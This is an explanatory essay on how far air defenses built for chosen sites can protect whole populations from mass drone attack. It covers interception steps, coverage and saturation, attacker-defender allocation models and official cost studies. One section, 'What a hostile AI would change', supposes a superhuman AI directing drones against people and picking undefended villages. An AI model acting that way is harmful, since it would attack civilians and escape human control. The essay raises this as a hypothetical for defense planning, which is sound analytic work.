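# Defending Whole Populations and Single Sites Against Mass Drone Attack

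## What air defense is built to protect

Air defense means finding hostile aircraft, missiles and drones and stopping them before they do damage. Militaries developed it to guard particular things, such as air bases, ports, capitals, power plants and troops in the field. Cheap drones strain that arrangement because an attacker can now send hundreds in a night, to a very wide range of targets. Whether a defense designed for chosen sites can cover everyone in a country depends first on what it takes to stop a single drone.

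### The steps of an interception

Every interception follows the same steps. A sensor detects something in the air. The defenders identify it as hostile, decide whether to engage it and with what, engage it, and then confirm that it is down or try again. In *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) divide the sequence into six steps (find, fix, identify, track, defeat, assess) and add that defenders usually have only minutes to complete them.

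Detection is often the hardest step. Militaries bought most of their radars to spot fast jets at high altitude, and those radars do badly with small, slow objects near the ground. The curve of the Earth makes this worse. A radar on a 10-meter mast has a line of sight of more than 400 kilometers to an airliner at 10,000 meters, but only about 54 kilometers to something flying at 100 meters, and hills, trees and buildings shorten that further. Manufacturers sell radars tuned to small drones. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published by the US Congressional Budget Office in July 2026, conservatively estimates their range at about 10 kilometers. Sensors that pick up a drone's radio link reach about 4 kilometers, and cameras reach 2 or 3.

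Many weapons reach less far than that. Jammers, which interfere with the radio link between a drone and its operator, reach 1.5 to 3 kilometers, and a handheld jammer about 500 meters. Small missiles and interceptor drones (cheap drones that destroy other drones in flight) reach roughly as far as the radars do. Detection has to reach further than the weapon so that people have time to think before the drone comes within range. A drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers in four minutes, and a jammer with a reach of 2.4 kilometers can act only during the last of those minutes.

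Defenders spend that time identifying the object and deciding whether to fire, because it might be an airliner or a friendly drone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US military's manual on the subject, separates the authorities to identify an object, to prepare to engage it and to fire on it, which commanders may delegate to different levels. The problem is worse over a country at peace. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021) warns that civilian traffic would force defenders to identify each target positively, and that any delay in doing so would badly weaken the defense. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) adds that coordination among local, state and federal agencies can slow a domestic base's response to an attack. Better sensors would reduce some of these delays, but they would not settle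 who has the authority to fire over a suburb.

Engaging a drone and confirming that it has been stopped also take time. A laser has to stay on its target until the target fails. A jammer targeting one drone's channel has to keep jamming it until the drone fails, and meanwhile it cannot jam drones on other frequencies. So each weapon is limited in how many drones it can handle at once, as well as in range.

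### Sites, borders and whole territories

Veldia is an imaginary country, a square 500 kilometers on a side with 20 million people. Its government owns enough equipment to defend ten places and picks the capital, four other cities, three air bases, a port and a power plant.

Veldia has point defense, which protects single sites or small areas. It could instead try perimeter defense, a line of sensors and weapons along its 2,000 kilometers of border and coast to stop attackers before they get inside. The main attraction of a perimeter is that it protects everyone behind it equally. But it has to hold along its whole length, and it can't stop a drone that takes off inside the country. Area defense means defending everything within a large territory, including places of no special value. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term more loosely, for fighters, long-range missiles and sensors that together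 defend "broad areas". Defense in that looser sense may still leave many gaps, so covering everyone requires area defense in the stricter sense.

Coverage is the share of territory or population within reach of a working sensor and a working weapon. The fullest defense that the Congressional Budget Office considered for a single military base protects about 1,440 square kilometers against small drones. Ten of these, one at each of Veldia's ten sites, would cover just under 6 percent of the country if none overlapped. The share of people covered would be much higher because people are concentrated in cities. If 8 million of the 20 million people live in the protected areas, coverage by population is 40 percent. Both figures are correct, and a government will naturally prefer to quote the second. The other 12 million people are soft targets, meaning people or property with little or no defense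 of their own.

Capacity, by contrast, is the number of drones a defense can stop in one place in one attack. Suppose each Veldian site can stop 20 drones, so the country can stop 200 in all, and 200 drones arrive.

| Where the 200 drones go | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to each of the ten sites | 200 | 0 |
| All to one defended site | 20 | 180 |
| All to places outside coverage | 0 | 200 |

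The middle row shows saturation, which means sending more drones at one place than its defenses can stop. Leakage, the share of launched drones that the defender fails to intercept, is 0, 90 and 100 percent in the three cases, even though the attack is the same size and Veldia owns the same equipment each time. A national total of weapons is therefore a poor guide to how safe anyone is unless one also knows where the drones are going. The bottom row shows what analysts call displacement, in which an attacker turns from a protected target to an unprotected one.

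Unlike the defenses in the table, real ones miss some drones well before they reach their limit. An attack can also overwhelm a layered system, and the Congressional Budget Office expects that a large enough one could overwhelm even the most complete base defense it examined. It reached a similar view in a 2026 study of a missile shield for the whole United States. The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* reported the analysts' caution that to "fully engage" an attack does not mean to "fully defeat" it. A defense can cover the whole country and still have too little capacity in any one place.

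Governments usually publish the interception rate, the share of launched drones that the defender reports shot down, jammed or lost. It is roughly 100% minus the leakage rate, but it relies on the defender's own reports. Neither rate measures harm, because a drone that gets through may fall in a field, and passive protection (warning, shelter, netting, and spreading people and equipment out) can reduce the damage from one that reaches its target.

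### Two kinds of drone

The word "drone" covers two quite different kinds of machine, and a defense against one can be useless against the other.

A long-range attack drone is a small pilotless aircraft that flies one way to a target hundreds of kilometers away or more. The best-known example is the Iranian-designed Shahed. *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026), an Associated Press account published by ABC News, reports that Ukraine's drones typically cruise at about 150 kilometers an hour, fly very low, and carry a payload of about 50 kilograms. It also reports a recent strike some 2,500 kilometers from the border. These drones are slow for aircraft, and their payload is light compared with a cruise missile's.

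A short-range drone has a range of up to a few tens of kilometers, and often much less. An operator usually steers it by live video. It carries a small payload, flies close to the ground, and can hover, turn and dart off, so sensors may misclassify it as a bird or a swaying tree. The two classes differ more in behavior than in speed, since a long-range drone mostly flies a route while a short-range one may follow a person.

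These differences matter from detection, the first step of an interception. A Shahed flying a preprogrammed route exchanges no signals with an operator, so radio detectors do not pick it up and a jammer has no control link to cut. Jamming its satellite navigation can still push it off course. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe how Ukraine finds such drones partly with microphones on cell phone towers, which pick up the sound of the engine and are used to direct mobile gun teams toward it. Because that network depends on a loud engine with a known sound, it would probably do little for a village within reach of small electric drones. A handheld jammer or overhead netting might help a good deal there, although the jammer would not work against the minority of short-range drones that fly without a radio link.

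Expensive equipment does not solve the problem. Heat-seeking missiles work less well against drones with electric motors, which give off little heat. The Congressional Budget Office limited its base study to drones under about 270 kilograms, reasoning that traditional antiaircraft systems can counter larger drones but not these. Guns can bring down either kind if the drone comes close enough. Still, Veldia could have excellent coverage against long-range drones and almost none against short-range ones, and a single national percentage would not show the difference.

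### Why militaries rank what they protect

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that there will usually be more assets to defend than means to defend them, and they set out a procedure for choosing. Planners first draw up a critical asset list, scoring each candidate on its criticality (how much the mission depends on it), its vulnerability (how easily an enemy could damage it, and how fast it would recover) and the threat to it (how likely an enemy is to attack it). Commanders then assign the available defenses, and the assets that receive some make up a ranked list called the defended asset list.

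The manual's sample lists, one for each of three phases of a campaign, all include "population centers," twice in third place and once in fifth, behind such things as air bases and seaports. But criticality means importance to a military mission. A farming district with 30,000 people scores close to zero on criticality, and also on threat, since few enemies would use scarce weapons there. This approach is sensible in a war between states, because a country that loses its air bases may soon be unable to defend its farming districts either.

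Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021), "We're not going to be able to defend every acre of North America." He preferred a thicker defense of fewer political, military and economic centers, and thought the budget figures favored preferential defense, which means concentrating limited defenses on some targets and leaving others open, ideally without the attacker knowing which. In a later interview with The Cipher Brief about plans for an "Iron Dome for America", Karako again said that the list of what one will defend is shorter than the list of what one would like to defend.

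Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said in November 2026 that Russia's air defense, like many others around the world, is "not necessarily designed to protect the entirety" of the country's territory.

Karako and Withington establish that today's defenses leave most places unprotected on purpose, but not that a whole country can't be defended against drones. Karako was talking about cruise missiles, which are faster than drones, cost far more, and would probably come in smaller numbers. He was also judging what a government will pay for, and prices change. Withington was describing what designers intended. An existing system might cover a larger area than its designers planned, or a government might build a different one.

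### What a hostile AI would change

The hard case is a hostile AI, a hypothetical system more capable than people that directs drones against humanity. No such system exists, so any account of its behavior rests on assumptions, which should be clear from the start.

One assumption is that the attacker has good information about where the defenses are. This is plausible, because active radars give away their position whenever they transmit. Withington thinks that Russia's systems have, after years of fighting, "given up their secrets" to an opponent with ordinary human analysts. If the assumption is wrong, preferential defense looks much better, because it works best when the attacker has to guess where the defenses are.

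The hostile AI can also wait for a defense to wear out or for its owners to lose interest, because it has no election, offensive timetable or anniversary to meet. Meanwhile, the defenders have to keep someone watching the screens all night, and the Congressional Budget Office expects counter-drone equipment to need replacing every four or five years.

The assumption that most undermines existing practice is that the AI has no interest in military or symbolic targets for their own sake. The threat score in the American procedure depends on enemies wanting roughly what past enemies wanted. If the AI wants something else, being unimportant no longer protects the farming district. An attacker that counts only people harmed may prefer to strike 30,000 undefended people rather than an air base well defended by guns. It is far from obvious that a hostile AI would reason this way, since people would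 use air bases and power plants to fight back.

None of this assumes that the AI has unlimited drones. If it did, it could saturate every defended site in Veldia and strike the villages too, so it would hardly matter where defense is thin.

### Where the evidence comes from

Mathematical models of attack and defense give exact answers, but those answers depend on assumptions about what each side knows and what each target is worth. Official cost studies use current prices for equipment that governments already buy, but they tend to be optimistic about operating conditions. The Congressional Budget Office assumed ideal conditions for every system when it calculated how many a base would need. It also left operators' pay out of its cost estimates.

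The records of recent wars are the only evidence of how defenses perform under real mass attack, but their reliability depends on who does the counting. When Russia announced that it had shot down 1,336 drones in a single night in November 2026, the Associated Press could not verify the figure, and official reports did not give the number that got through. Civilian casualty monitoring counts people killed and injured, which matters more than the number of drones shot down. However, it misses cases in places that monitors cannot reach, and it cannot show how many more people would have been injured without jammers and nets.

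Nobody has observed a hostile AI choosing targets, so arguments about AI scenarios cannot be tested against real cases. Readers can still check whether the reasoning is consistent and whether it fits how drones and defenses have performed under human control.

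## Models of an attacker who picks the least defended target

Economists and operations researchers study displacement with a two-move game. A defender divides a fixed budget among several sites. An attacker then sees how the sites are defended and strikes where the expected loss is greatest, which is the harm a successful strike would do multiplied by its chance of success. Much of this work followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States was choosing which cities and buildings to guard against terrorists. An older branch comes from Cold War plans to protect cities against nuclear missiles. Hardly any of it concerns drones, but a village near a well-defended air base is in much the same position as an unguarded bridge near a guarded one.

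### The basic game

Since the attacker moves last, the defender can work out in advance how the attacker will respond to any plan. If a plan leaves one site with a higher expected loss than all the others, the attacker will strike it, and the defender would have done better to move some money there from other sites. So in the best plan, every defended site has the same expected loss, and every undefended site would lose no more than that even if a strike on it were certain to succeed. A larger budget lowers this shared expected loss and allows more sites to be defended.

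Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out the best allocation of a defender's resources in four settings. In the baseline, guarding one site does not protect any other. In the second, the defender can also spend on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. The other two settings add threats that are partly natural, such as disease, and a defender who is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts...*, point out that extra protection in Powell's game lowers the expected loss at the protected site but raises it at the alternatives, because an attack on them becomes more likely.

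The defender's best plan depends on whether the attacker sees the defenses before choosing a target. If both sides had to commit at the same moment, being predictable would put either at a disadvantage, so the best plans would usually involve some random choice. When the attacker sees the defenses first, the defender has a single best plan and no reason to randomize. This second case seems to fit radars and launchers that stay in place for years.

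### A country in four tiers

Suppose a country of 4 million people has one city of 1,000,000, ten cities of 100,000, 100 towns of 10,000 and 1,000 villages of 1,000, so a quarter of the population lives in each tier. The attacker makes one strike, which would harm everyone at an undefended site. Each unit of defense at a site divides the expected loss there by e, about 2.72. A site of v people with x units therefore has an expected loss of v × e^(−x). Holding that loss to a level L takes ln(v/L) units, or no units if the site has L people or fewer.

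| Worst expected loss from one strike | Sites defended | Units needed | Total expected loss if every site takes one strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.3 | 3,100,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 28 | 2,110,000 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 283 | 1,111,000 |
| 100 | 1,111 | 2,841 | 111,100 |

Holding the worst loss to 10,000 takes 4.6 units at the largest city and 2.3 at each of the ten next largest, about 28 in all. Each further tenfold cut takes roughly ten times as many additional units as the one before. This is because dividing the worst loss by e takes one more unit at every defended site, and the number of defended sites grows from 1 to 11 to 111 to 1,111. In the last step, nine-tenths of the additional units go to the villages.

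This result depends on several assumptions. Each unit protects only one site, so nothing spent on the capital helps a village. A unit also costs the same everywhere, and even the first dollar buys some protection, whereas a real village would need a sensor, a weapon and a crew before it had any defense. The example therefore understates the cost of the bottom tier. The result also depends on the number of villages. With 100 instead of 1,000, the defense in the last row would need only about 770 units.

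The assumption that a strike harms everyone at the site is the most doubtful one for drones. A nuclear weapon might come close to doing so, but a drone carrying 50 kilograms harms only the people near the point of impact, whether the municipality has a million residents or a thousand. If no strike anywhere could harm more than 100 people, all 1,111 sites would be equally attractive, and defending only some of them would no longer reduce the worst loss. Cutting that loss from 100 to 10 would take 2.3 units at every site, or about 2,560 in total. Drones probably fall somewhere between the two versions, since people in cities live closer together.

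In Powell's border case, a unit of border defense divides the expected loss at all 1,111 sites at once, so 6.9 units there would achieve as much as 283 at the sites. A border unit should cost far more, though, because it has to hold along the whole frontier. If it costs as much as 50 site units, it is not worth buying to protect 11 sites but is worth buying to protect 111. The cheapest way to hold the worst loss to 1,000 is then to spend 28 units on the 11 largest cities and the equivalent of 115 on the border, which is about half the cost of defending the sites alone. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) studies the same choice and applies its model to a case study. But a border is made up of stretches, and an attacker who can find the weakest site can presumably find the weakest stretch.

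### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

In the models so far, the attacker measures a site's value in people, as the defender does. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) lets the two sides value sites differently. The attacker knows its own values, sees the defenses and picks the site with the highest product of value and chance of success. The defender knows only the probabilities of the attacker's possible values, and chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss.

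Bier found that a site can be too secure. Extra protection at a strong site of modest value pushes the attacker toward a weaker, more valuable one, so a defender who cannot improve the weaker site may do better to leave the money unspent. Bier also found that leaving a low-value site undefended can be the best plan, even if an attack on it is sure to succeed. Bier thought American practice did the opposite. Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of federal preparedness grants, and a program meant for the seven highest-risk cities grew to cover 80 within about a year. Bier adds that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign that a defense is working.

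In Bier's analysis, the defender can keep lowering the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets is bounded. That condition is easy to meet for a list of ports and power plants, but much harder to meet for people, who live nearly everywhere.

Uncertainty about the attacker's values makes the defender hedge, and the amount of hedging depends on the details of the model. Wang and Bier (2012) showed this for ten large American urban areas in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*. They used two hypothetical experts who ranked the areas differently, then inferred the motives that would explain each ranking. When the model included only property loss and population, an unidentified motive carried 31 percent of the weight for one expert and 40 percent for the other. Adding air and bridge traffic cut those shares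 to 24 and 18 percent and moved money between cities. The budgets themselves mean little because the experts weren't real, but they show that the choice of data can change which cities are protected.

Bier finds that the defender in this game should reveal its plans, because a visible defense steers the attacker toward places whose loss the defender minds less, which a hidden defense cannot do. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, call this the defender's first-mover advantage. They also let the attacker choose how much effort to make, and find that more defense can either discourage the attacker or provoke a larger attack to make up for the lower chance of success. A defender who plans against a fixed number of drones assumes that more defense will not provoke a larger attack.

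The case for openness has exceptions. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are weak. Spending heavily on a weak site protects it but may also reveal its weakness. Mathews and Lowenberg cite later work in which secrecy helps because neither side knows what the other can do, or because defenses come in discrete units and the sites are of similar value. Interceptors come in discrete units and villages are of similar value, so secrecy may suit the defense of a population better than openness.

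### Mueller's case against protection

In *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, the political scientist Mueller (2010) starts from the displacement of attacks to other targets and comes to doubt the value of most protection. The argument has eight premises. The number of possible targets is essentially infinite, with some five million commercial buildings in the United States alone. Terrorists are few and mostly not very competent. They often pick targets for convenience, which makes the choice close to random, and the chance that they will hit any particular target is close to zero. If they find one target protected, they can move to another, so making one safer makes others less safe. Most targets are easy to damage but can be rebuilt fairly soon at a tolerable price. There is no adequate way to protect a very wide range of targets short of closing them down.

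Mueller advises comparing any protective measure with a "null case," in which the government does nothing and uses the money it saves to rebuild and compensate victims. For example, an American program sought to protect about 200 important bridges. A terrorist set on attacking a bridge could move on to the 201st, or to one of some 590,000 highway overpasses, and it is hard to say what society would have gained from the program.

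Mueller's premises are in some tension, since an attacker who chooses at random does not react to defenses and an agile one does, but his argument needs only one of these to be true at a time. Guarding a site against a random attacker is mostly wasted because the attack would almost never have come there, and guarding it against an agile attacker is wasted if the attack moves somewhere just as bad. The evidence for agility is good. Mathews and Lowenberg cite statistical studies in which terrorists shifted from hijackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors, and from government and military targets to businesses and private individuals as the official targets became harder to hit. Other premises, such as small numbers and limited competence, describe human terrorists and need not hold for a hostile AI.

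The usual reply is that an attack displaced to a less crowded place does less harm. In the four-tier country, the first 2.3 units move the strike from a city of a million to a city of 100,000, and the expected toll falls by 900,000. Mueller's argument is consistent with this, because it concerns attackers who turn to an unprotected target "of more or less equal consequence." The dispute is about how unequal the targets are. Mueller mentions suicide bombers in Israel who found shopping malls well protected and blew themselves up in the street instead. The Israelis claimed that fewer people died as a result, but Mueller doubts that malls are deadlier, since shoppers spread out inside them and pedestrians often crowd together outside.

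For drones, the answer depends on the payload. If a strike on the capital would harm many more people than a strike on a village, protecting the capital lowers the toll per strike and the reply succeeds. If every strike harms a few dozen people wherever it lands, Mueller is closer to right, and protecting the capital mainly changes who is harmed. Either way, the null case doesn't suit people well. Mueller limits the point about rebuilding to material targets, because nobody can bring back the dead. Money saved on interceptors could still go to shelters and warning systems, which seems a better null case for a population than compensation.

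### Many strikes at once

The defense prevents a larger share of losses against a single strike than against a mass attack. The 283-unit plan cuts the worst single strike from 1,000,000 victims to 1,000, a reduction of 99.9 percent. If the attacker can strike every site once, the same plan cuts the total from 4 million to 1.1 million, or 72 percent, and the victims include all 1,000,000 villagers. The mass attack still gives the defender no reason to move any units, because another unit always saves the most where the remaining loss is highest, and that rule produced the plan.

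An attacker may also strike one site again and again. Cold War theorists dealt with this by setting how many weapons an attacker must use to be sure of destroying each target. *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (Karr, 1981) analyzes one such scheme, called a Prim-Read deployment. Weapons reach each target one after another, and the defender must assign interceptors without knowing how many more are coming. The scheme assigns the most interceptors to the earliest weapons, so that each weapon is equally likely to be the one that destroys the target. If it takes ten weapons to be sure of destroying the target, each has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that does.

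In the four-tier country, the defender could place enough interceptors that an attacker would need 1,000 weapons to destroy the largest city, 100 for each city of 100,000, 10 for each town and 1 for each village. Each weapon would then destroy 1,000 people's worth of target on average wherever the attacker sent it, so an attacker who knew the whole plan would gain no advantage. If an interceptor works 80 percent of the time, Karr's formula gives a requirement of about 6,900 interceptors, compared with the 4,000 weapons the attacker would need to destroy everything. Reducing the average loss to 100 people's worth of target per weapon would take about 120,000 interceptors.

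Karr's scheme rests on what the paper calls the target defense principle: a defended target should never become less attractive than an undefended one until the attacker has destroyed it. Otherwise the attacker goes elsewhere and the interceptors go unused. Bier's warning about making a site too secure makes the same point by a different argument. The model assumes that a single weapon getting through destroys the target, as a nuclear warhead would but a drone would not. It also assumes that defenders cannot move interceptors between targets during an attack, which is more realistic for drones because most counter-drone weapons have a short range.

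### Preferential defense

Preferential defense can save places that would be lost if the defender spread interceptors evenly. For example, suppose an attacker has 180 weapons to use against 90 identical towns, and any weapon that gets through destroys its town. The defender has 90 interceptors that never miss. If each town gets one interceptor, the attacker sends two weapons to each town and destroys all 90.

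The defender could instead draw lots, giving two interceptors to 30 towns, one to another 30 and none to the rest. If the attacker does not know the result, each weapon sent to a town, up to three, adds one-third to the chance of destroying it. However the attacker divides the 180 weapons within that limit, they destroy 60 towns on average. The other 30 survive only because the attacker wastes some weapons. If the lots leak, the attacker can destroy every town with exactly 180 weapons by sending one to each undefended town, two to each town with one interceptor and three to each town with two.

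Bracken, Brooks and Falk (1987), in *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, study this version of the problem, with identical targets and an attacker who knows how many interceptors there are but not where they are. They look for plans that do well over a range of attack sizes. An earlier paper, Bracken, Falk and Tai (1986), *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size*, examines what happens when the defender plans for one attack size and the attacker, knowing this, chooses another. In the 90-town example, a plan made for 180 weapons saves no towns against 270. The best plan for 270 puts one, two, three or four interceptors in each of 36 towns, with nine towns at each number, and none in the other 54. It saves 18 towns against 270 weapons and 27 against 180, only slightly fewer than the plan for 180 would save against the smaller attack. However, it requires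 the government to abandon 54 towns in advance, while the plan for 180 abandons 30.

A democracy would find it hard to hide which towns are undefended. It could not tell the people living there without the scheme failing, and they would have good reason to move or demand protection if they knew. Radars are also hard to hide because an attacker can detect their signals. Small mobile teams and interceptor drones in ordinary vehicles would be easier to hide, at least until they first fired. The value of secrecy varies from case to case. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School built a planning model for placing missile interceptors in which the attacker sees every placement. They also built variants that restrict what each side knows, to measure how much secrecy is worth.

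Defenders have less need to hide which targets they will protect if they can choose after the attack begins. *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* (Cunningham, 1989) examines interceptors that engage warheads in mid-flight, when the defender can still choose which targets to save. This lets one stock of interceptors protect many places. Drone interceptors with a range of about 10 kilometers can be shared among neighboring villages but not across a whole country.

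### The price of saving more people in 1964

*Damage Limiting*, a declassified Pentagon study from January 1964, estimates what it would cost to save increasing shares of the American population in 1970, projected at 210 million. It combines fallout shelters with defenses against missiles and bombers, and assumes that the attacker knows where the defenses are. The figures below are for 400 reliable Soviet missiles aimed at cities, on top of a separate attack on military targets.

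| Total spending (billions of 1960s dollars) | What it buys | Population surviving | Cost of each added percentage point (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Existing shelters | 30% | |
| 5.8 | Fallout shelter for everyone | 52% | 0.26 |
| 15.1 | The same, plus defenses at 15 target areas | 58% | 1.6 |
| 23.2 | The same, with 30 target areas | 62% | 2.0 |
| 35.9 | The same, with 60 target areas | 66% | 3.2 |

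The shelters saved 46 million people at about $125 per person. The last step saved 8 million at about $1,500 per person. An even cheaper shelter program, costing $70 million, would alone have raised survival from 30 to 38 percent.

Active defense yields a poor return partly because the attacker shifts to undefended targets. In the study, the attacker does best by avoiding defended areas until the remaining undefended targets are worth less per missile than the defended ones. If the Soviets had attacked targets in order of value regardless of defenses, the $15.1 billion program could have saved up to 14 percentage points more of the population.

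The attacker could also build more missiles. The study priced a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. For each one the Soviets added, the United States would have had to spend another $80 million on shelters and active defenses to keep about 62 percent of Americans alive, or $500 million to keep 82 percent alive. The ratio of American to Soviet spending fell to roughly even if American forces could also destroy Soviet missiles before launch, but it rose again if the Soviets spread their missiles out. Glenn Kent, the Air Force general who led the Pentagon's work on the subject, later wrote in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), that the main conclusion was that a larger attack could overwhelm any investment in limiting damage, and at less expense.

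None of these prices applies to drones, and cheap interceptors could make the cost ratio between attack and defense far more favorable to the defender than it was in 1964. The order of spending may carry over better, with passive protection for everyone first and active defense afterward for the places with the most to lose.

### Swarm-defense papers from 2026

Recent engineering research on drone swarms mostly studies a different problem, judging by two papers from 2026. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Pandey and Muniraj (2026) place the defended asset inside a fixed cylinder that all the attackers try to enter, while faster defending drones try to catch them first. In simulations, the defenders neutralized 99.9 percent of attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6 percent with imperfect sensing. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*,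 a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen (2026) models drones defending high-value assets at fixed positions. Planning that treated evasive intruders as rational opponents raised the estimated chance of stopping all of them from 94.6 to 96.8 percent.

Both papers assume a fixed place to defend and defenders that are faster than the attackers. The simulated intruders in Allen's report do not respond to the defenders' positions, so they cannot turn away from a strong defense toward a weak one. In the terms of the four-tier example, this research makes a unit of defense more effective at a site that already has sensors and interceptors. This is useful because it lowers the cost of every row in the table. But neither paper considers how many such sites a country would need, or an attacker who flies to the next town instead.

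## Cost studies of defending sites, borders and whole territories

Official cost studies use equipment that governments can buy, rather than the abstract units of the allocation models. American studies estimate the cost of guarding one base against small drones and give several estimates for guarding a continent against missiles. None estimates the cost of protecting everyone in a country from small drones, but the published figures are detailed enough to work out roughly what that would take.

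### How cost grows with the size of a country

The cost of point defense grows with the number of sites, so guarding ten ports costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. The cost of perimeter defense grows with the length of the border, and the cost of area defense grows with the territory inside it. Among countries of the same shape, border length rises with the square root of area. Veldia, the imaginary square country, has 2,000 kilometers of border and 250,000 square kilometers of land. Doubling the length of its sides would double the border and quadruple the land. A larger country therefore pays less per square kilometer for perimeter defense, but not for area defense.

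The number of radars in a perimeter or an area defense depends on how far each one reaches, and the curve of the Earth sets an upper limit. The usual formula for the radar horizon is

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometers, h₁ is the height of the radar in meters and h₂ is the height of the target. The factor of 4.12 comes from treating the Earth as a third larger than it is, because air bends radio waves slightly downward and lets a radar reach a little past the visible horizon. For a radar on a 10-meter mast and a drone at 50 meters, the square roots are 3.16 and 7.07, and d is about 42 kilometers. That is 12 kilometers less than for a drone at 100 meters, or about five minutes less warning at 150 kilometers an hour.

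Small drones return such a weak echo that even a specialized radar detects them only within about 10 kilometers, which is usually short of the horizon. This limit matters much more for defending an area than for defending a border.

| Radar range | Radars along Veldia's border | Radars to cover all of Veldia |
|---|---|---|
| 42 km | 24 | about 55 |
| 10 km | 100 | about 960 |

The border figures assume that the radars' circles of coverage just touch, and the area figures assume the pattern that leaves no gaps with the fewest radars. In that pattern, each radar accounts for an area about 2.6 times the square of its range. Shortening the range from 42 kilometers to 10 multiplies the number of radars needed by about four for a border and by more than 17 for an area.

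The cheaper border line is also thin. A drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour crosses a strip 20 kilometers wide in at most eight minutes, and after that no radar tracks it.

### The price of defending one base

A July 2026 study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of defending a hypothetical base measuring 5 miles by 5 miles. CBO chose that size because the most important parts of most American bases, including command staff, barracks and family housing, would fit inside it. CBO compared five sets of equipment that the Pentagon already buys.

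| Option | Equipment | Area protected (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 handheld jammers | 25 |
| 2 | 12 fixed radio detectors with jammers | 100 |
| 3 | 4 radars and the 12 fixed jammers | 302 |
| 4 | 4 radars and 4 interceptor systems | 557 |
| 5 | Everything in the other options | 557 |

Options 3, 4 and 5 also include a command system that links the parts. Defense Daily's *CBO Says Upfront Costs To Protect Military Installations From Drones* lists purchase prices from $1.2 million to $73.6 million. Option 5 covers no more ground than Option 4, but its additional equipment lets it engage more drones at once.

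Equipping a base with Option 5 costs $74 million, and supporting the equipment costs $5 million a year. These figures exclude the crew because the office expected the services to use troops they already have. If the Army had to add soldiers, each base would need a company of 66 to keep watch in three shifts, at $6.6 million a year. The figures also exclude research, which costs over $300 million a year across the Pentagon.

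Replacement makes a larger difference. One base would cost about $500 million over 20 years, nearly seven times the initial $74 million, if the military bought a new set every five years, reused the towers and power lines, and paid for the additional company. The office expects a set to last five years at most.

The Congressional Budget Office assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of sites, because each site is independent and the threat to it is local. A hundred bases would cost $7.4 billion to equip and $500 million a year to support. On the same assumption, all 824 installations in the federal database would cost about $61 billion to equip. At 25 square miles each, their total area would equal 0.7 percent of the contiguous United States.

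Linear scaling also assumes steady prices. The office thought prices would hold because many companies sell comparable systems, and a recent Pentagon request for information about a counter-drone demonstration drew 135 responses. That is decent evidence that prices would hold for an order of 100 sets. An order of 5,000 might lower prices through mass production, or raise them if everyone needed the same radar parts at once.

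### From one base to a whole country

The office did not extend its figures to the whole country, but they can be scaled to the contiguous United States, which has about 2.96 million square miles of land. If each site protects 25 square miles, covering that area would take 118,400 sites, which would cost $8.8 trillion to equip. If each protects 557 square miles, it would take about 5,300 sites, which would cost $390 billion.

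The $8.8 trillion figure is too high because it includes a full set of equipment for every five-mile square, as if each square stood alone. In a continuous grid, four squares meet at each corner, and one radar there can serve all four. The country would therefore need one radar and one interceptor system per square, rather than the four of each that an isolated base needs. The equipment also reaches well beyond the edge of its own square, so the squares could be larger.

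The $390 billion figure is too low because it assumes each site protects 557 square miles, an area only the interceptors can cover. The fixed jammers protect 100 square miles and the handheld ones 25, so only the interceptors can defend a house ten miles from the base. That house would also get very little warning, because a drone approaching from the side away from the base might not come into radar range until it arrived. The sites' rounded coverage areas also have to overlap to leave no gaps, which requires more sites.

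A spacing of 100 square miles keeps most of the country within reach of both jammers and interceptors and gives a middle figure of $2.2 trillion.

Most of the land has few people on it, so the calculation is worth repeating for just towns and cities. The Census Bureau classifies roughly 100,000 square miles of the United States as urban, and about four-fifths of the population lives there.

| Area per site (square miles) | Sites for all land | Cost to equip | Sites for urban land | Cost to equip |
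|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 118,400 | $8.8 trillion | 4,000 | $296 billion |
| 100 | 29,600 | $2.2 trillion | 1,000 | $74 billion |
| 557 | 5,300 | $390 billion | 180 | $13 billion |

If each site covers 25 square miles, equipping urban land costs about $1,100 per resident, while equipping the rest costs more than $120,000 per resident. The four-tier country showed the same pattern, with most of the units in the last step going to villages. A sensible government would defend the villages but not the forest between them, which would greatly reduce the rural cost. It would still pay far more per person in the countryside, because even a hamlet of 200 people needs a sensor, a weapon and someone on watch at night.

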